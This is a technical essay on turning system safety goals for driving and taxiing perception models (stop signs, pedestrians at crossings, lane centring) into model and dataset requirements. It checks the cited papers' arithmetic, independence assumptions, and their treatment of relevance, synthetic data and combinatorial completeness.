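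Keeping three separate limits on the model would be better. Paterson and colleagues themselves write that a single threshold can rarely define safe performance, and they go back to comparing misses and false detections when they choose between candidate models. Mean average precision also gives every error equal weight. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, point out that missing a car parked 50 metres away in the next lane lowers a detector's score as much as missing one 10 metres ahead on a collision course.

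The robustness requirement is for the model to keep its score of 0.90 as conditions vary. Rain and fog range from none to high, the glare angle goes up to 60 degrees, and the ambient light is normal, bright or dark. The sign may be severely damaged, and up to half of it may be hidden. The requirement does not specify whether the model must reach 0.90 at each level or only on average. With an average, good results in dry weather could offset bad ones in heavy rain.

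Paterson and colleagues suggest checking that the model's requirements are the right ones by expert review or by simulating a system that meets them. The simulation's result depends heavily on how the engineers distribute the permitted errors. A simulated car will probably cope if its detector fails on a random 5 per cent of frames, but not if it misses one sign in 20 completely.

### Pedestrians at a crossing

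*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) starts from a car that must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. The car drives in daylight on UK roads, in varying weather, and its camera takes 30 images a second. When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians who are on it or within a metre of it. It may miss a person in at most one frame in five, and it must place each person within 50 centimetres of their true position.

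Gauerhof and colleagues explain the 50 metres as the distance in which a car can stop comfortably from 60 km/h on a damp road, if it slows by about 20 km/h each second. But a car braking at this rate stops in 3 seconds, at an average speed of 30 km/h (8.3 m/s), so it needs only 25 metres. At 60 km/h, it would cover the other 25 metres in 1.5 seconds. That time could be used to confirm the detection and apply the brakes, and some of the distance could be a gap in front of the crossing, but they mention none of these.

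The braking figure might also be wrong. Slowing by 20 km/h each second is more than half the acceleration of gravity, which few passengers would find comfortable. At 10 km/h each second, the car would need exactly 50 metres to stop, leaving no time for anything else.

The missing 25 metres affect the data requirements. If the 50 metres include time to confirm a detection, the first detection can happen at 50 metres, but if the car has to start braking there, the detection must already be confirmed. Gauerhof and colleagues seem to intend the second reading, since they want sufficient confidence at 50 metres and expect less certain detections farther away. The car travels 8 metres during half a second of confirmation, so the dataset would need people at 58 metres or more, where they look smaller.

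Pedestrians who appear small in an image are much harder to detect. Gauerhof and colleagues trained a network on a public dataset and measured its log-average miss rate, which averages the share of missed people over several false-alarm rates. The miss rate was 47 per cent for unobstructed pedestrians 50 to 75 pixels tall and 8 per cent for those 100 to 200 pixels tall.

The limit of one miss in five frames has a better explanation. The car's computer may be too slow to identify everything in every frame, and the next component ignores changes that last a single frame. But if testers count over 150 frames, the limit allows 30 misses in a row, during which the car travels 17 metres. The explanation supports a stricter rule of no more than one miss in any five successive frames. A detector that missed one frame in ten at random would break this rule in about 8 per cent of five-frame windows.

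*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) works directly from runs of missed detections. In its example, a car is approaching a stopped car. The moving car's tracking software loses an object after nine consecutive misses, and a physics calculation shows that five more would lead to a crash. A team could immediately turn this into a requirement that the detector must never miss the stopped car 14 times in a row.

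Gauerhof and colleagues leave unnecessary stops out of their analysis, so they set no limit on false detections. A detector that reported pedestrians all over the crossing in every frame would therefore meet all their performance requirements. They mention that a fuller safety analysis could add a requirement not to stop unnecessarily.

For robustness, they require the detector to perform in all situations within the ODD and despite defined component failures, such as a scratched lens. "All situations" is hard to test. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) adds explicit operating conditions to the crossing requirement so testers can evaluate the model on one well-defined part of the ODD at a time.

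Engineers can also look for troublesome conditions by experiment. Bennaceur and colleagues built a similar braking system in a driving simulator and used an evolutionary algorithm to vary the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction, and the weather. The car sometimes failed to brake for children, for people crossing from left to right, and in bad weather. For each failure, a team can change the system (including its training data), refine the requirement, or state the limits of the domain more clearly. Bennaceur and colleagues treat failures in extreme fog as a sign that the domain needs clearer limits. They acknowledge that the search covers only the features built into the simulator.

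### Keeping a car in its lane

*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the most complete numerical derivation. In its example, a car 1.8 metres wide drives at 31 m/s (about 70 mph) in a highway lane 3.7 metres wide. A learned component detects the lane markings, a tracker uses them to estimate the car's sideways position, and a controller steers. The system must keep the car within a safe area, with a failure probability below $10^{-8}$ per hour.

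This places two requirements on the perception software. Its error in the car's sideways position must not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames, with a failure probability of $4.7 \times 10^{-9}$ per hour. When it stops detecting the markings, it may extrapolate from earlier detections for no more than 0.94 seconds. The second limit later appears as 94 frames, which implies 100 frames a second, so 143 frames last 1.43 seconds, in which the car travels 44 metres. A car in the centre of the lane has 0.95 metres on either side, so an error of 0.66 metres leaves a margin of 0.29 metres.

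Shahbeigi and colleagues then write the requirements on the learned component in a structured syntax, with a slot for each thing that such a requirement should specify. With a conventional template, which has no slot for a permitted error rate, engineers might only require the detector to send the tracker the positions of any visible markings. The example here uses figures from Shahbeigi and colleagues for the perception software, but its context and confidence are invented.

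| Slot | Example |
|---|---|
| Context (part of the ODD) | On a straight highway in dry daylight, |
| Condition | when lane markings are visible, |
| Metric | the sideways position error |
| Relation and acceptance criterion | shall not exceed 0.66 metres |
| Number of inputs | for more than 143 consecutive frames, |
| Probability of failure | with a failure probability below $4.7 \times 10^{-9}$ per hour, |
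| Confidence | with 95 per cent confidence. |

The syntax makes omissions easy to spot. In the crossing example, the slots for failure probability and confidence would be empty. But the confidence slot needs a better definition. Shahbeigi and colleagues, who leave the details to later work, describe it both as how often the condition must hold, such as 90 per cent of the time, and as the uncertainty about the requirement. The first meaning changes what the component must do, while the second concerns how strong the evidence must be.

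#### From failures per hour to accuracy

The next step is a requirement on the model's accuracy, meaning the share of all its answers that are correct. Shahbeigi and colleagues want the probability of failure over 143 frames to stay below $6 \times 10^{-10}$. Because one failure makes another more likely, they include a growth factor of 1.05. They calculate that the error rate per frame must be below 0.027, so accuracy must be at least 0.973. They don't give the formula, but one can reproduce their result by making each successive failure 1.05 times as probable as the one before and multiplying all 143 probabilities:

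$$\prod_{i=0}^{142} \left(p \times 1.05^{\,i}\right) = 6 \times 10^{-10} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.027$$

If this is the formula they used, the calculation is unsound, because the "probability" of a further failure exceeds 1 from the 76th frame onwards and reaches about 27 by the last frame. If the probability is capped at 1, the same limit permits an error rate of about 0.24, so the figure of 0.973 looks cautious.

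Shahbeigi and colleagues then set the requirement at 0.889, which allows about four times as many errors as 0.973 does. They say they balanced the calculated figure against the protection that other parts of the system provide and against offline validation results. The first reason could be good, but they don't show how much protection the other parts provide. The second is more worrying, because if developers lower a limit to suit the results they already have, those results will almost certainly meet it.

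The accuracy requirement of 0.889 also has no effect, because any model with the required recall (above 0.910) and precision (above 0.995) will meet it. For every 1,000 markings the model correctly detects, those two limits allow at most about 99 misses and 5 false detections. Accuracy is therefore at least $1000/1104 \approx 0.906$, even with no correct rejections to raise it.

However, recall and precision do not guarantee that the model meets the stricter limit of 0.973. If markings are visible in every frame, a model with a recall of 0.910 misses them in 9 per cent of frames, over three times the calculated error rate of 2.7 per cent.

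#### Treating frames as independent

To derive the recall and precision limits, Shahbeigi and colleagues also use the rule that the model must not go 94 frames without detecting a marking. They conclude that the share of frames without a detection must be at most 0.798. This number matches a simple calculation:

$$0.798^{94} \approx 6 \times 10^{-10}$$

The calculation assumes that frames are independent and that each has the same probability of a missed detection. But the car moves only 31 centimetres between frames, so a marking that is too worn to detect in one frame will probably be too worn in the next. If the outcome changed only once every 47 frames, or about twice a second, two consecutive stretches of missed detections would be enough to break the rule. The probability of that is $0.798^2 \approx 0.64$.

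The calculation also underestimates the risk even if frames are independent. It gives the probability that one particular stretch of 94 frames has no detections, but an hour contains 360,000 frames and almost as many such stretches. The expected number of runs of at least 94 frames without a detection is about $4 \times 10^{-5}$ per hour. If every such run were a system failure, the failure rate would be over 4,000 times the permitted rate.

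Real detectors do make long runs of errors. In tests on recorded drives, Kaul and colleagues found one system that reported a non-existent object about 20 metres ahead for 19 seconds, and another that missed a vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds. They were looking for critical errors, so these cases do not show how common such runs are. But $0.798^{94}$ would be a fair estimate only if long runs were practically impossible.

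Shahbeigi and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They note that some failures always recur when a particular input triggers them, and that developers must eliminate these failures because no probability limit can control them. However, the numerical limits then depend on developers having found all such failures first.

#### An error in the wrong unit

The last requirement on the model is that the average mean squared error in the position of correctly detected markings must be below 0.66 metres. Mean squared error is in square metres, so the unit is wrong. If the limit is meant to be 0.66 square metres, the typical (root-mean-square) error can be as high as 0.81 metres, more than the 0.66 metres the perception software can tolerate.

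Correcting the unit would not be enough, because the higher-level requirement limits how long a large error may last, and an average over the whole test set does not measure duration. For example, a model with no error in half of its frames and an error of 0.93 metres in the other half has a root-mean-square error of 0.66 metres. If the frames with errors were consecutive, the car could be almost at the edge of its lane for far longer than 1.43 seconds.

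### A more formal method from aviation

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, offers a method with an explicit formula and assumptions. His example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. Losing the warning counts as a minor failure because pilots also watch for the signs. The permitted probability of this failure is $10^{-3}$ per flight hour. Pai takes a limit of $2 \times 10^{-4}$ per taxi operation on the probability that the learned component fails to confirm a sign from an earlier safety assessment.

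The detector gets 12 images in which to find the sign. It must work at distances of up to 85 metres. At the top taxiing speed of 15.4 m/s, the aircraft travels 46 metres during the pilot's 3-second reaction time and another 20 metres under maximum braking of 6 m/s². That leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, which is enough for 12 images if the detector processes ten a second. The crossing example does not include a derivation like this.

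Software after the model confirms a sign if at least 6 of the 12 images contain a detection, so the component fails if the model misses the sign in 7 or more. If each image has the same miss probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability of failure is

$$P(\text{fail}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{12-i}$$

This equals $2 \times 10^{-4}$ when $p$ is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives a failure probability of about $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and leaves some room for error. The model must therefore have a recall of at least 0.9 in testing. A detector can miss one image in ten and still meet a limit of one failure in 5,000, because the later software needs a detection in only half of the images.

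Pai also calculates how many test images the team needs. He wants the measured error rate to be within $\epsilon = 0.012$ of the true one (half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124), with at most a $\delta = 0.001$ chance of a larger discrepancy. A standard bound called Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$n \ge \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta} \approx 26{,}393$$

independent images. The bound holds for any distribution, and so it is pessimistic. With a normal approximation, which Pai mentions as an alternative, the number falls to about 6,800. Either way, a team can trace the size of its test set back to a probability of failure.

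Another of Pai's requirements fits badly with these. It allows the model to miss at most 18.7 per cent of the images in a set of 12, which means two images. But a model with exactly the permitted miss rate of 0.1 would, by chance, miss three or more in about 11 per cent of approaches. Pai has also not yet covered false detections, and he accepts that this omission makes his requirements too optimistic.

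The derivation again depends on the assumption that errors are independent, but Pai admits that the 12 images are a correlated sequence. He argues that the assumption is acceptable for setting requirements, provided that testers do not rely on it when they check the finished component. He reasons that random errors lie between perfect behaviour and consistent failure, and that requirements based on them meet the safety limit by construction.

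This isn't convincing. A model could detect nine out of ten signs in every image of them and never detect the tenth, perhaps because it is dirty. It would miss the sign in 10 per cent of images and so meet Pai's requirement, but the component would fail on one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit. The requirement of 0.1 works as a target for developers, but meeting it is not evidence that the component is safe.

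Testing the whole component on correlated images, as Pai instructs, would catch this model. It would also need much more data, because each approach to a sign would count as only one trial. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure probability is below $2 \times 10^{-4}$, testers would need about 15,000 independent approaches with no failures.

Existing driving datasets are far below this scale. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) used two public datasets of laser scans, KITTI and nuScenes, to test whether car detectors kept their share of wrong detections below a given limit when conditions changed. When they counted each recorded drive as one independent unit, neither dataset was large enough to show that a detector met any of the limits.

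### What passes to the data

Most of the requirements on the model are now specific enough for a team to start writing data requirements. The main inputs from the three driving examples are these:

| | Stop signs | Crossing | Lane centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Rain, fog, glare, ambient light, hidden or damaged signs | UK roads, daylight, varying weather, worn sensors | US highway, with the weather and other features that affect detection |
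| Range | Signs up to 80 metres away | People 50 metres away, and probably further | Undetected markings for up to 0.94 seconds |
| Tolerance | 1.2 metres | 50 centimetres | 0.66 metres |
| Classes | Stop signs, and objects that resemble them | People on the crossing or within a metre of it | Lane markings, and debris or paint fragments that are not markings |

The conditions and ranges determine what the team must collect. They have to be measurable first, because a recording crew can't tell which rain counts as "high" without a rate in millimetres per hour. The tolerances limit how wrong the labels can be. If labels can be off by 20 centimetres, a detector whose estimate is within 50 centimetres of a pedestrian's labelled position might be 70 centimetres from the true one.

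The classes need definitions that labellers can apply. For lane markings, Shahbeigi and colleagues use a minimum length of 30 centimetres to exclude debris and fragments of worn paint, and they expect to revise it after testing. The classes must also include things the detector should ignore, because a dataset with a stop sign in every image cannot be used to measure how often the detector reports one on an empty road.

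Testing a limit on consecutive errors requires continuous recordings at the frame rate of the real camera. Individual photographs cannot show whether a detector loses a lane marking for 94 frames in a row or a stopped car for 14. Testers also need enough separate recordings to count as independent trials.

The permitted error rates are much harder to convert into data requirements. Pai's calculation converts an error rate into a number of test images, but not into the number of training images needed to achieve that rate. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave deriving dataset requirements to future work.

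## Relevance of the data to the intended use

Relevance requirements specify how closely the data must match the domain where the system will operate. In Hawkins and colleagues' example of a diagnostic system for X-ray images in UK hospitals, each image must be representative of those from the types of machine used there. This excludes images with processing artefacts from machines used elsewhere. For a car's object detector, each image must come from a realistic camera position, which excludes aerial views.

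### Two meanings of relevance

In both examples, relevance is a test applied to each image separately. Gauerhof and colleagues use the word the same way when they write that developers should exclude irrelevant data. A team can apply such a requirement by checking each item and discarding those that fail.

Other sources treat relevance as a property of the whole dataset, so a single image cannot meet or violate the requirement. Paterson and colleagues define relevance as the extent to which the development data represent the operating environment and the system. European aviation guidance is more exact. According to *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency treats data as representative if their sampling follows the distribution prescribed for the input space, and it expects developers to check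 this with statistical goodness-of-fit tests.

A dataset can easily pass the filter without being representative. Suppose the factory cart spends 30 per cent of its working time in darkness. Its developers have 1,000 images, all from the cart's own camera in its own yard, but only 60 of them show the yard at night. Every image belongs to the intended domain. A chi-squared test compares the observed counts $O$ with the expected counts $E$:

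$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(O-E)^2}{E} = \frac{(60-300)^2}{300} + \frac{(940-700)^2}{700} \approx 274$$

A properly sampled dataset would exceed 3.84 only about one time in 20, so this one fails by a huge margin.

A dataset can also match the prescribed distribution without being relevant to the intended use. If the developers used 300 night images and 700 day images from another company's yard, the dataset would match the distribution exactly, because the test compares only the parameters that someone chose to record.

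The result also depends heavily on the size of the dataset. A dataset of 50 images, of which 10 show night, passes with a statistic of 2.4. A dataset of 100,000 images, of which 30.5 per cent show night, fails with a statistic of 11.9, although the difference is almost certainly harmless. A better requirement would specify a share of night images between, say, 27 and 33 per cent and a minimum number of images.

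The sources also disagree about whether the distribution of features belongs under relevance; *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* puts suitable distributions under completeness. A representative dataset will usually conflict with a requirement for equal numbers in each class. Developers should therefore write the relevance filter and the distribution as separate requirements. Test data used to estimate an overall miss rate need natural proportions, or a correction for unnatural ones, but training data can reasonably contain extra night images.

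### Relevance at the pedestrian crossing

Gauerhof and colleagues write five relevance requirements for the data, using the example of a car that must stop if a pedestrian is crossing. They derive each one from the requirement to stop, together with the ODD or the car's camera.

| Relevance requirement | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Every image shows a road from a vehicle's point of view. | The detector receives images from a car approaching a crossing. |
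| Crossings are of a type found on UK roads. | The car must stop at crossings, and its ODD contains only UK roads. |
| Pedestrians are of a type that may use UK crossings. | The car must stop for the people who use them. |
| The image format is representative of the car's own sensors. | Lenses differ in distortion, colour fringing and darkening towards the corners, which can harm a model trained with another camera. |
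| The camera position is representative of the car's own. | The detector must place people within 50 centimetres of their true position. |

On a flat road, a person's feet appear lower in the image when the camera is higher. Suppose a network learns to estimate distance from images taken 1.3 metres above the road, and the car's camera is at 1.4 metres. The network would place a person who is 50 metres away at $50 \times 1.3/1.4 \approx 46.4$ metres, an error of about seven times the 50-centimetre limit. But if the network only draws boxes, and later software calculates distances from the true camera height, the 10-centimetre difference in height hardly matters. Gauerhof and colleagues accept images from a camera just below the rear-view mirror for a car whose camera is just above it. Whether they are right depends on which part of the system calculates the distance.

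As worded, all five requirements only restrict which images can be used, so a team could satisfy them with 80,000 images of one zebra crossing in Leeds, taken on a single afternoon. The team could even use images taken at night, although the ODD is restricted to daylight.

The requirement on pedestrians excludes almost nobody, since nearly anyone may use a crossing. It makes more sense if read as requiring the dataset to include the full range of people who use crossings. Gauerhof and colleagues seem to read their own requirements this way, because they fault a public dataset for having no Pelican crossings (where pedestrians press a button to stop the traffic). But the wording of the requirement on crossings only restricts which ones may appear, so another assessor could reasonably disagree with this criticism.

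### German images for a car on UK roads

The images for the stop-sign detector must represent those from the car's own camera, and must show only road signs found on UK roads. Hawkins specifies that the camera requirement covers both the type of camera and its mounting position. However, the developers use about 52,000 images of 43 classes of sign, taken on German roads with a different camera. They justify this on the grounds that the two cameras have comparable performance and identical resolution, and that they removed signs that do not apply in the UK.

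*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* uses a dataset of only German road signs as its example of data not relevant to UK roads. Showing that data are relevant to the intended use therefore requires a lot of justification.

Identical resolution is weak evidence that two cameras produce similar images. Suppose both cameras produce images 1,920 pixels wide, but one has a 60-degree field of view and the other a 100-degree one. A stop sign 75 centimetres wide and 80 metres away would be about 16 pixels wide in the first camera's images and 8 in the second's. "Comparable performance" might include the field of view, but Hawkins does not list the characteristics the developers compared. The justification also omits the mounting position.

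Removing foreign signs leaves several other differences. One is that the remaining signs may not look the same in both countries. Stop signs are nearly identical, so the German images may well be good enough for that class. But a British give-way sign has the words "GIVE WAY" on it, and the German one is a blank triangle. If the developers keep every class that exists in the UK, they will keep images of a give-way sign that the car will never meet. There seems to be little research on how much such differences matter. *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany* (2021) found no earlier systematic comparison of how well machines read different countries' designs.

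The surroundings of road signs also differ between Germany and Britain. Germans drive on the right, so a detector trained on German street scenes may learn to associate most signs with that side. The training images will also contain no red British postboxes, which the detector might mistake for stop signs. Hawkins and colleagues advise checking that images for a pedestrian detector include the road furniture of the countries where the system will operate. Removing images from the German dataset cannot add postboxes or British signs that have no German equivalent.

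A more basic problem may be that the images show almost nothing around the signs. Hawkins does not name the dataset, but its size and 43 classes match the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark. Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues (2025) explain in *Synset Signset Germany* that the images in that benchmark are cropped to roughly the size of the sign. If this is the dataset, a detector could not learn from it how to find a small sign in a full frame.

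A medical example from Hawkins and colleagues is a better guide. Developers who use US hospital data for a UK system should state how local demographics, policies and equipment differ, and how each difference affects the data's validity. The stop-sign justification covers the equipment and the removal of some signs, but not the other differences between the countries.

A direct test would help more than any of these comparisons. The developers could record 400 separate stop signs on UK roads with the car's own camera. If the detector finds 95 per cent of stop signs in both Germany and the UK, its measured rate on the 400 would have a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. The test would probably detect a fall to 90 per cent, but not one to 94 per cent.

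### Images from outside the domain

Some data from outside the domain can make a model safer. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* notes that, counter-intuitively, adding samples the system is very unlikely to encounter can increase relevance. Some of these samples are adversarial inputs, which an attacker designs so that a model confidently misclassifies them but a person would not. Developers can include them in training with the correct labels, and can also add a "dustbin" class for inputs that belong to none of the real classes.

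The cart's ODD excludes snow, for example, but its developers may want it to recognise snow and stop. They need pictures of snow for this, and a filter that accepts only images from within the ODD would remove them all.

The filter works better if it refers to what the model should do with an image. A snowy scene labelled "outside operating conditions" is relevant to teaching the cart when to stop, but not to measuring how often the detector misses people within the ODD. The team could require that label on every image from outside the ODD and exclude those images from the data used to estimate the miss rate.

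Which data are relevant also depends on the system's architecture. Pai, like Kaakai and colleagues, expects the surrounding system to keep unsuitable inputs away from the model. If a separate snow detector does this for the cart, the snow images belong in that detector's dataset, and the person detector may not need them.

### Weights from another system

The developers of the stop-sign detector use transfer learning, starting with a network from an autonomous truck and adjusting its weights using their own data. Paterson and colleagues reason that the truck and the car encounter similar driving scenes, so the truck network's weights should be close to those needed for the car.

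The truck's dataset influences the finished model, but the data requirements apply only to the development, internal test and verification data. The truck's camera was probably mounted well above the height of a car's. The images might come from a third country, or the labellers might have ignored partly hidden signs. The developers could satisfy all five data requirements without discovering any of this.

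This is even harder when the weights come from a general-purpose network trained on pictures from the internet. Nobody chose those pictures for a stop-sign detector, and the developers may have no list of them to filter. But banning such weights could make the detector worse. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga et al., 2026), a review of how detectors perform in unfamiliar conditions, reports that one family of detectors does well on unfamiliar data after pretraining on massive datasets, and substantially worse after training on smaller ones.

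A team that reuses pretrained weights can still require that they come from a trustworthy source, as *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* advises for borrowed datasets. Malicious entries in a dataset can create a backdoor, which makes the model behave as an attacker wants on particular inputs, and pretrained weights can also contain one. The team can try to rule out overlap between the pretraining data and the verification data, although this may be impossible if the supplier doesn't publish a list of the pretraining data. It can also test the adjusted model where the old and new uses differ most, for instance on signs seen from a car's height.

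These checks provide evidence about the finished model, but they do not make its pretraining data relevant to the intended use. The safety case should therefore state that some of the model's training data met no data requirement.

### Synthetic rain and glare

Hawkins's stop-sign developers also have too few images of heavy rain. They add synthetic images, using a generative model for rain and glare, and simple mathematical models for fog. They then inspect a random sample of the synthetic images to check that they are relevant and accurate.

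AMLAS asks developers to identify the gaps between a simulation and reality, and to demonstrate that these gaps do not matter for building a safe system. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* likewise expects evidence that the synthesis process represents the real world. It lists an open challenge, which is to show that synthetic data suit the real domain and not just the quirks of one simulator.

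A recent study suggests why inspecting individual images is not enough. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026) used six methods to add fog, rain, snow or darkness to 40 clear-day images from car cameras. Three AI models then judged whether each result looked convincing and left the rest of the scene intact. Rain images from the best generator, Alibaba's Qwen Image Edit Plus, had an acceptance rate of 93.3 per cent, the same as real photographs of rain.

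Ruck and colleagues also compared the images as distributions. They used a neural network to convert each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images have similar lists, and measured how far each image lay from the real ones for that condition. Held-back real images scored between 0.2 and 3.2, while even the best synthetic images scored between 6.3 and 185.0. By this measure, images that pass when checked individually can still fail to match real conditions as a set.

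Part of this gap comes from the design of the experiment. Ruck and colleagues doubt that the distance is reliable for night images, and the synthetic images were made from clear-day scenes, which differ in structure from real scenes in bad weather. But the stop-sign developers would have the same structural problem if they added rain to dry scenes. Rain also changes the traffic, the headlights and what people wear, and a generator that preserves the original scene will leave most of that out.

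The judges may have rejected some real photographs because light rain is hard to see. A generator that always produced obvious rain could then match the acceptance rate for real images without producing any light rain.

Random inspection can also miss images in which the generator altered the scene. Across all four conditions, the judges rejected about 5 per cent of Qwen's images, two-thirds of them solely for altered scene content. If about 3.5 per cent of generated images have this fault, a random sample of 50 has a 17 per cent chance of containing none ($0.965^{50} \approx 0.17$). For a stop-sign detector, the altered content could be the sign itself. The generators in this study date from 2025, and newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes.

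Realism may not reliably predict whether synthetic images are useful for training. According to *Do Generative Metrics Predict YOLO Performance?* (2026), it is unclear which measurements of synthetic images, if any, reliably predict whether adding them will improve a YOLO detector, the type used in the stop-sign example. Hofmeijer and colleagues report that varied synthetic images often help more than realistic ones. Developers may deliberately give objects strange textures and lighting so that the real world looks like one more variation, but a filter for realism would reject these images. Adding even a few real images often improves the detector substantially, but Hofmeijer and colleagues suspect that the gap between synthetic and real images may never close completely, because nobody can anticipate every real variation.

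Training a model on synthetic images and testing it on real ones gives more direct evidence. Sielemann and colleagues did this with classifiers for 43 types of German traffic sign. A classifier trained on real images was correct on 99.9 per cent of the real test images. One trained on their new synthetic dataset scored 98.3 per cent, and one trained on an older synthetic dataset scored 76.4 per cent. The classifier trained on the new dataset still made about 17 times as many errors as the one trained on real images.

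Synthetic images need to meet a higher standard when developers use them for testing. The classifier trained on real signs misclassified 0.1 per cent of real images but 10.6 per cent of the new synthetic ones. A team that relied on the synthetic test would have overestimated the classifier's error rate on real images about a hundredfold, and with other synthetic images it might have underestimated the rate. Sielemann and colleagues conclude that developers need a way to relate results on synthetic data to results on real data they have not yet seen.

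The stop-sign example does not link its artificial haze to real fog. Hawkins reports that the chosen model keeps its required score up to a haze level of 0.5, with the haze added to the images artificially. To use this result, the developers would have to determine what visibility in metres corresponds to 0.5, and then check the model on at least some photographs of real fog.

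## Completeness over the operating conditions

A dataset is complete if it covers the conditions, and the combinations of conditions, over which the model must work. The robustness requirement lists those conditions, which come from the ODD. Hawkins and colleagues want data requirements to follow the dimensions of variation in that list. Completeness is therefore relative to the list. The factory cart's dataset, for example, doesn't need to include snow because snow isn't one of the cart's listed conditions.

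*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* separates completeness, which concerns the combinations present in the data, from representativeness, which concerns their proportions. It advises teams to check the proportions first, on the grounds that correcting them means adding data, which would invalidate an earlier check of the combinations. This order seems backwards, because adding images of rare combinations changes the proportions but cannot remove any combination already in the dataset.

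### Requirements for the pedestrian crossing

For the car that must stop at a crossing, Gauerhof and colleagues derive five completeness requirements from their two robustness requirements, which cover the operational design domain (ODD) and component failures.

| The data shall include a sufficient range of… | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| environmental factors | The ODD includes variable weather and different daylight conditions. |
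| pedestrians | People in the ODD differ in age, size, gait and pose, and cross alone or in groups. |
| distances from the crossing | The car must decide whether to stop at 50 metres, and people look smaller from further away. |
| levels of occlusion | Other objects can partly hide a pedestrian. |
| effects of system failures | Parts wear out, and a scratched lens changes the image. |

A network can come to rely on a feature that hardly varies in its training data. For example, if everyone in the images is walking, the network may miss someone who is running.

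All five requirements contain the vague word "sufficient", so a team could claim that almost any dataset meets them. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency-braking system, adapts these requirements and deliberately removes the word. The system's data must cover the complete range of environmental factors in the ODD, distances from 10 to 100 metres, and pedestrian speeds from 0 to 15 km/h. The data must also show an upright pedestrian from every angle the car's sensors can capture.

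A tester can check these requirements much more easily and can also see what they omit. The requirement on angles covers only upright pedestrians, so it does not require images of a person who has fallen on the road.

Each requirement still concerns only one factor, so a dataset could include rain, distant people and partly hidden people without any image of a distant, partly hidden person in the rain.

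### Every combination for the stop signs

The stop-sign example has a stricter requirement. Hawkins asks for data samples "that represent each viable combination" of the six features in the robustness requirement:

| Feature | Levels | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high | 4 |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high | 4 |
| Glare angle | none, 0°, 30°, 60° | 4 |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark | 3 |
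| Share of the sign hidden | none, 10%, 50% | 3 |
| Damage to the sign | none, minor, severe | 3 |

If every combination is viable, there are

$$4 \times 4 \times 4 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 1{,}728$$

of them. Hawkins also describes completeness as the extent to which the features are present for all classes, and the dataset has 43 classes of sign. That makes $1{,}728 \times 43 = 74{,}304$ cells to fill with about 52,000 images. Even if no two images fell in the same cell, 30 per cent of the cells would be empty. The developers also set aside a fifth of the images for internal testing, which leaves about 41,600 for development, enough for at most 56 per cent of the cells.

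Limiting the requirement to stop signs does not solve the problem. If the 52,000 images were spread evenly over the classes, about 1,209 would show stop signs, still fewer than 1,728.

The developers therefore have to exclude many combinations as not "viable". Suppose they argue that glare comes from the sun, so it cannot occur in the dark, in medium or high fog, or in medium or high rain. There are then $4 \times 4 \times 3 = 48$ combinations of rain, fog and light without glare, and $3 \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 = 24$ with it. Combining these 72 with the nine combinations of hiding and damage gives 648. With 43 classes there are 27,864 cells, so the 52,000 images could now fill every cell, but with fewer than two images per cell on average.

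This rule would be hard to defend because it removes combinations that do occur. Headlights cause glare at night, and a low sun sometimes shines through heavy rain. Such combinations are rare and probably dangerous, so a completeness requirement ought to keep them.

"Viable" also has to be defined before anyone collects data. If it means "physically possible within the ODD", the developers can list the exclusions and an assessor can challenge each one. If it means "practical to obtain", the requirement constrains very little, because the developers can call any missing combination impractical.

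One image per cell also provides very little evidence. For testers to be 95 per cent confident that a detector misses fewer than 5 per cent of stop signs in a cell, it would have to detect all of 59 separate signs in that cell ($0.95^{59} \approx 0.049$). For 648 cells, that is 38,232 stop signs.

### Counting each feature separately

Hawkins checks the requirement by counting the images at each level of each feature. The published table has dashes in place of the counts, but the developers found from this count that they had too few images of heavy rain.

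Such a table can show that a dataset fails the requirement, but not that it passes. An empty column for high rain means that every combination with high rain is missing. But a dataset of 52,000 images could have 13,000 at each level of rain and 13,000 at each level of fog and still be incomplete. If the fog in every image is as heavy as the rain, the dataset contains only 4 of the 16 combinations of rain and fog, and lacks, for example, any image of thick fog on a dry day.

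The table also doesn't show which combinations of conditions are missing, and developers need a list of these to fill the gaps. If they see only that high rain is scarce, they might add synthetic rain to a few thousand clear, bright images of undamaged signs. The total for high rain would then look sufficient, although most of the combinations with high rain would still be missing.

To produce that list, someone has to record the conditions in every image. *Specifying Operational Design Domain in Autonomous Driving for Comprehensive Data Evaluation* (Barzamini, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) presents FODSE, a tool that automates part of this work. ODD terms such as "lane markings" are too vague to check in a dataset, so FODSE refines each term into specific variants, then looks for those variants in the data. It does this with AI models that can look up reference material and interpret images.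 On two widely used driving datasets, it classified lane-marking variants with up to 96.8 per cent accuracy and types of road user with up to 97.8 per cent.

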